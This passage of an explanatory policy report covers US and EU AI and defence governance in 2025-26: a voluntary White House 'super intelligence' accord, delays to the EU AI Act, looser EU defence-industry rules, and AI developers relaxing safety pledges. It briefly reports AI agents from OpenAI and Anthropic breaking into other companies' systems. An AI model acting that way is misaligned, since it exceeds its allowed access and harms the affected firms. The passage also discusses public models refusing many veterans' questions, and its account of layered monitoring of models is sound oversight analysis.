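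Within a week of the order, Trump also sent national security agencies a memorandum telling them to adopt AI faster. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and better protection of frontier models against foreign adversaries. The administration was speeding up military adoption while adding a light check for everyone else.

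### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the White House now calls "super intelligence". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive both sets of findings.

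The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that lawmakers could later write the accord's measures into law, and that the accord followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

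Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and, through xAI, SpaceX signed the accord, making up four of the eight suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic also signed, despite its exclusion. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing. Companies can therefore sell to the military and promise more civilian oversight in the same year, but they may not keep that promise. A voluntary commitment gives a supplier little basis for refusing a large customer that asks for an exception.

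### Europe's delay

The AI Act already excludes military systems, so European defence ministries had little reason to weaken it. In its *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (June 2025), the European Commission proposed easing other rules for the defence industry but proposed no changes to the Act. It only restated the exclusion and reminded governments that they could set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers can legally test high-risk systems under supervision.

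The delay to the high-risk duties came from a different package, on digital rules, which the Commission proposed that November. The Commission argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards explaining how were late, and that simpler rules would help European firms compete. It did not base its case for the delay on defence. More than a hundred civil society groups attacked the digital package as a retreat on fundamental rights.

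EU legislators approved the delay in time for it to take effect in July 2026. The high-risk duties for a hospital's emergency triage system will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028. The same law tightened the Act in one respect by banning AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

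A defence ministry that buys the same product as a hospital will also wait longer to benefit from the civilian rules. This is the reverse of spillover, because a decision about civilian safety affects the military.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models went ahead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

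### Easier rules for European arms makers

In contrast, EU legislators have openly loosened civilian rules for defence in other fields. The Commission argued that the EU had written many of its rules for peacetime, while intelligence services expected Russia to be able to test NATO's defences within three to five years. Europe's already low stocks of artillery ammunition had shrunk further because of aid to Ukraine. Governments could borrow and spend up to €800 billion more on defence, but manufacturers could not use that money to build factories until they had permits.

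According to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures*, national authorities will normally have 42 working days to decide whether to grant a permit for a defence project such as a new factory. They can extend this to at most 102 working days in exceptional cases, including when they need more time to resolve risks to workers or the environment. If they miss the deadline, the permit counts as granted.

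Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said companies would wait at most 100 days instead of up to four years. He must have meant working days, since 102 working days come to more than 20 weeks, but the change is still large.

Automatic approval is the riskiest part. If a company wants to fill shells with explosive near a town and the local authority has too few engineers to finish its review, the company still gets its permit on day 103. Two provisions reduce the risk. Authorities must still tell the company within eight working days which requirements come with the permit, and countries may make exceptions for a "grave risk" to human health or national security, as The Brussels Times' *New EU defence laws promise speed, collaboration, and industrial growth* reports. A country that makes no such exception will depend on its authorities finishing their reviews by the deadline.

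The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, already let a country exempt certain substances in specific cases where defence required it. The Commission thought governments had used this too cautiously and proposed that exemptions no longer be limited to specific cases, according to the European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry*. The Commission proposed similar exemptions from the rules on chemical labelling and on biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives.

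Committees in the European Parliament wanted a stricter test, requiring companies to show that an exemption was essential for maintaining defence capability. The final compromise kept the Commission's amendments, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to boost EU defence industry and readiness*. Under the recitals of the new regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), an exemption need only be "justified as necessary in the interests of defence", though governments should also balance it against a high level of protection for health and the environment.

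Countries may now also leave sensitive information out of their reports on persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down very slowly and include the PFOA used in firefighting foam. Governments have a legitimate interest in hiding what their weapons contain, but problems will be harder to notice if nobody has to report them. Mandatory reports helped Britain track TNT poisoning in the First World War.

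EU law limits the working week to 48 hours on average, with some exceptions. None of the three laws in the defence package changes that limit. The dispute is over how governments may interpret the limit and a separate law, the European Defence Industry Programme, which Parliament approved in November 2025.

The main objections come from industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions. In *Urgent call to support the amendments protecting workers' rights in EDIP* (2025), the federation and three other union bodies warned that the programme would allow exceptions to workers' rights in making "crisis-relevant defence products". The exceptions would apply to the entire supply chain, so they could cover a firm that makes only screws or wiring. industriAll Europe also objected to possible exceptions to environmental, health and safety rules at production sites. Parliament passed the text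 without the unions' amendments.

The unions had raised a similar complaint in 2023, when an EU law to increase ammunition production encouraged more flexible working hours. Both the unions and the arms companies have an interest in the outcome. The British factory records from 1916 give the unions much better evidence against very long working weeks than against moderate overtime.

Parliament approved the package's three laws in September 2026, with 530 to 549 votes in favour and 92 to 125 against. Governments gave final approval on 9 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to new laws boosting defence industry* (2026). The regulation on chemicals appeared in the EU's official journal on 3 November and took effect 20 days later. The law on procurement and transfers is a directive, so each country must still write it into national law. It is much too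 early to say whether the laws have harmed anyone or how much faster factories are opening.

The package is mainly an exemption, but it also has some effect on civilians, who work in the factories and live near them. Its effects could spread further, since the Commission wants its simplifications to cover technologies and materials with both military and civilian uses "where relevant". A plant that makes components for both cars and missiles would be a likely candidate.

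### Developers' own standards

On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause developing more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe serious.

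Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for one company to make promises while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous enough to require a pause, that the US government had turned towards competitiveness, and that no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. It promised to publish regular risk reports and safety plans instead.

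Time reported that Anthropic had decided on the change over the preceding months, so the coincidence of dates is not evidence that Hegseth caused it. Hegseth was asking Anthropic to remove its two limits on military use, and Anthropic refused. A company that wanted to appease the Pentagon would hardly have given up a promise the Pentagon had not asked about while keeping the two limits it wanted removed.

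OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might lower its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies cited competitors, not the military. Military contracts could still add to the competition by giving each developer another reason to be first, but no public evidence shows how much they contributed.

Google is a stronger case for military influence because defence was part of its stated reason for the change. In February 2025 it removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. The promise had covered all of Google's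 customers, so its removal also affects what the company might sell to a civilian police force. Google still says it will respect international law and human rights, and no civilian product is known to have changed as a result.

No public document shows a developer weakening the civilian version of a model because of a military contract. The EdgeRunner study offers some evidence that this hasn't happened. OpenAI released GPT 5.2 in December 2025, about six months after its first Pentagon contract, and the public model still refused nearly all of the veterans' questions. If military demand had loosened the civilian product, the model should have answered more of them. However, OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks two months after that release, so later models would be a better test. Researchers could put the same questions to each new public version and see whether refusals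 fall. If they did, researchers would still need to rule out the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI reduced refusals because customers dislike unnecessary ones.

### Staff letters and polls

The most successful staff protest was at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees, nearly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. It also wrote the promise on weapons and surveillance that it removed in 2025.

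Later letters achieved less. In 2024 around 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked the company to end its military contracts, without success. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands for mass domestic surveillance and for killing without human oversight. OpenAI signed its classified agreement the same week. That April nearly 600 Google employees tried and failed to stop their company's deal. They were only about 0.3% of the 190,000 people who work for Google's parent company, although researchers who are hard to replace may have disproportionate influence.

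OpenAI strengthened its terms on surveillance within days of signing. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and had looked opportunistic. By then, staff, customers and outside critics had complained, and Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, so it is impossible to say whose objections mattered most. Together, the objections probably changed the contract's wording, but they did not stop the deal.

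Polls show broad support for limits on AI. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed. The question did not mention the military, so the result gives little evidence of whether people would exempt military AI from the rules.

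In late 2020, Ipsos asked about 19,000 people in 28 countries how they felt about using weapons in war that select and attack targets without human intervention. About 61% were opposed and 21% in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, commissioned the poll.

The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he told them the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. A poll might find a majority against Anthropic's limit if it described a warship under attack by a swarm of boats, and a majority for it if it described the strike on the school in Minab.

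Neither poll appears to have changed a decision. Trump ordered his challenge to state AI laws about three months after Gallup published its results, and Congress has still not passed a law against lethal autonomous weapons.
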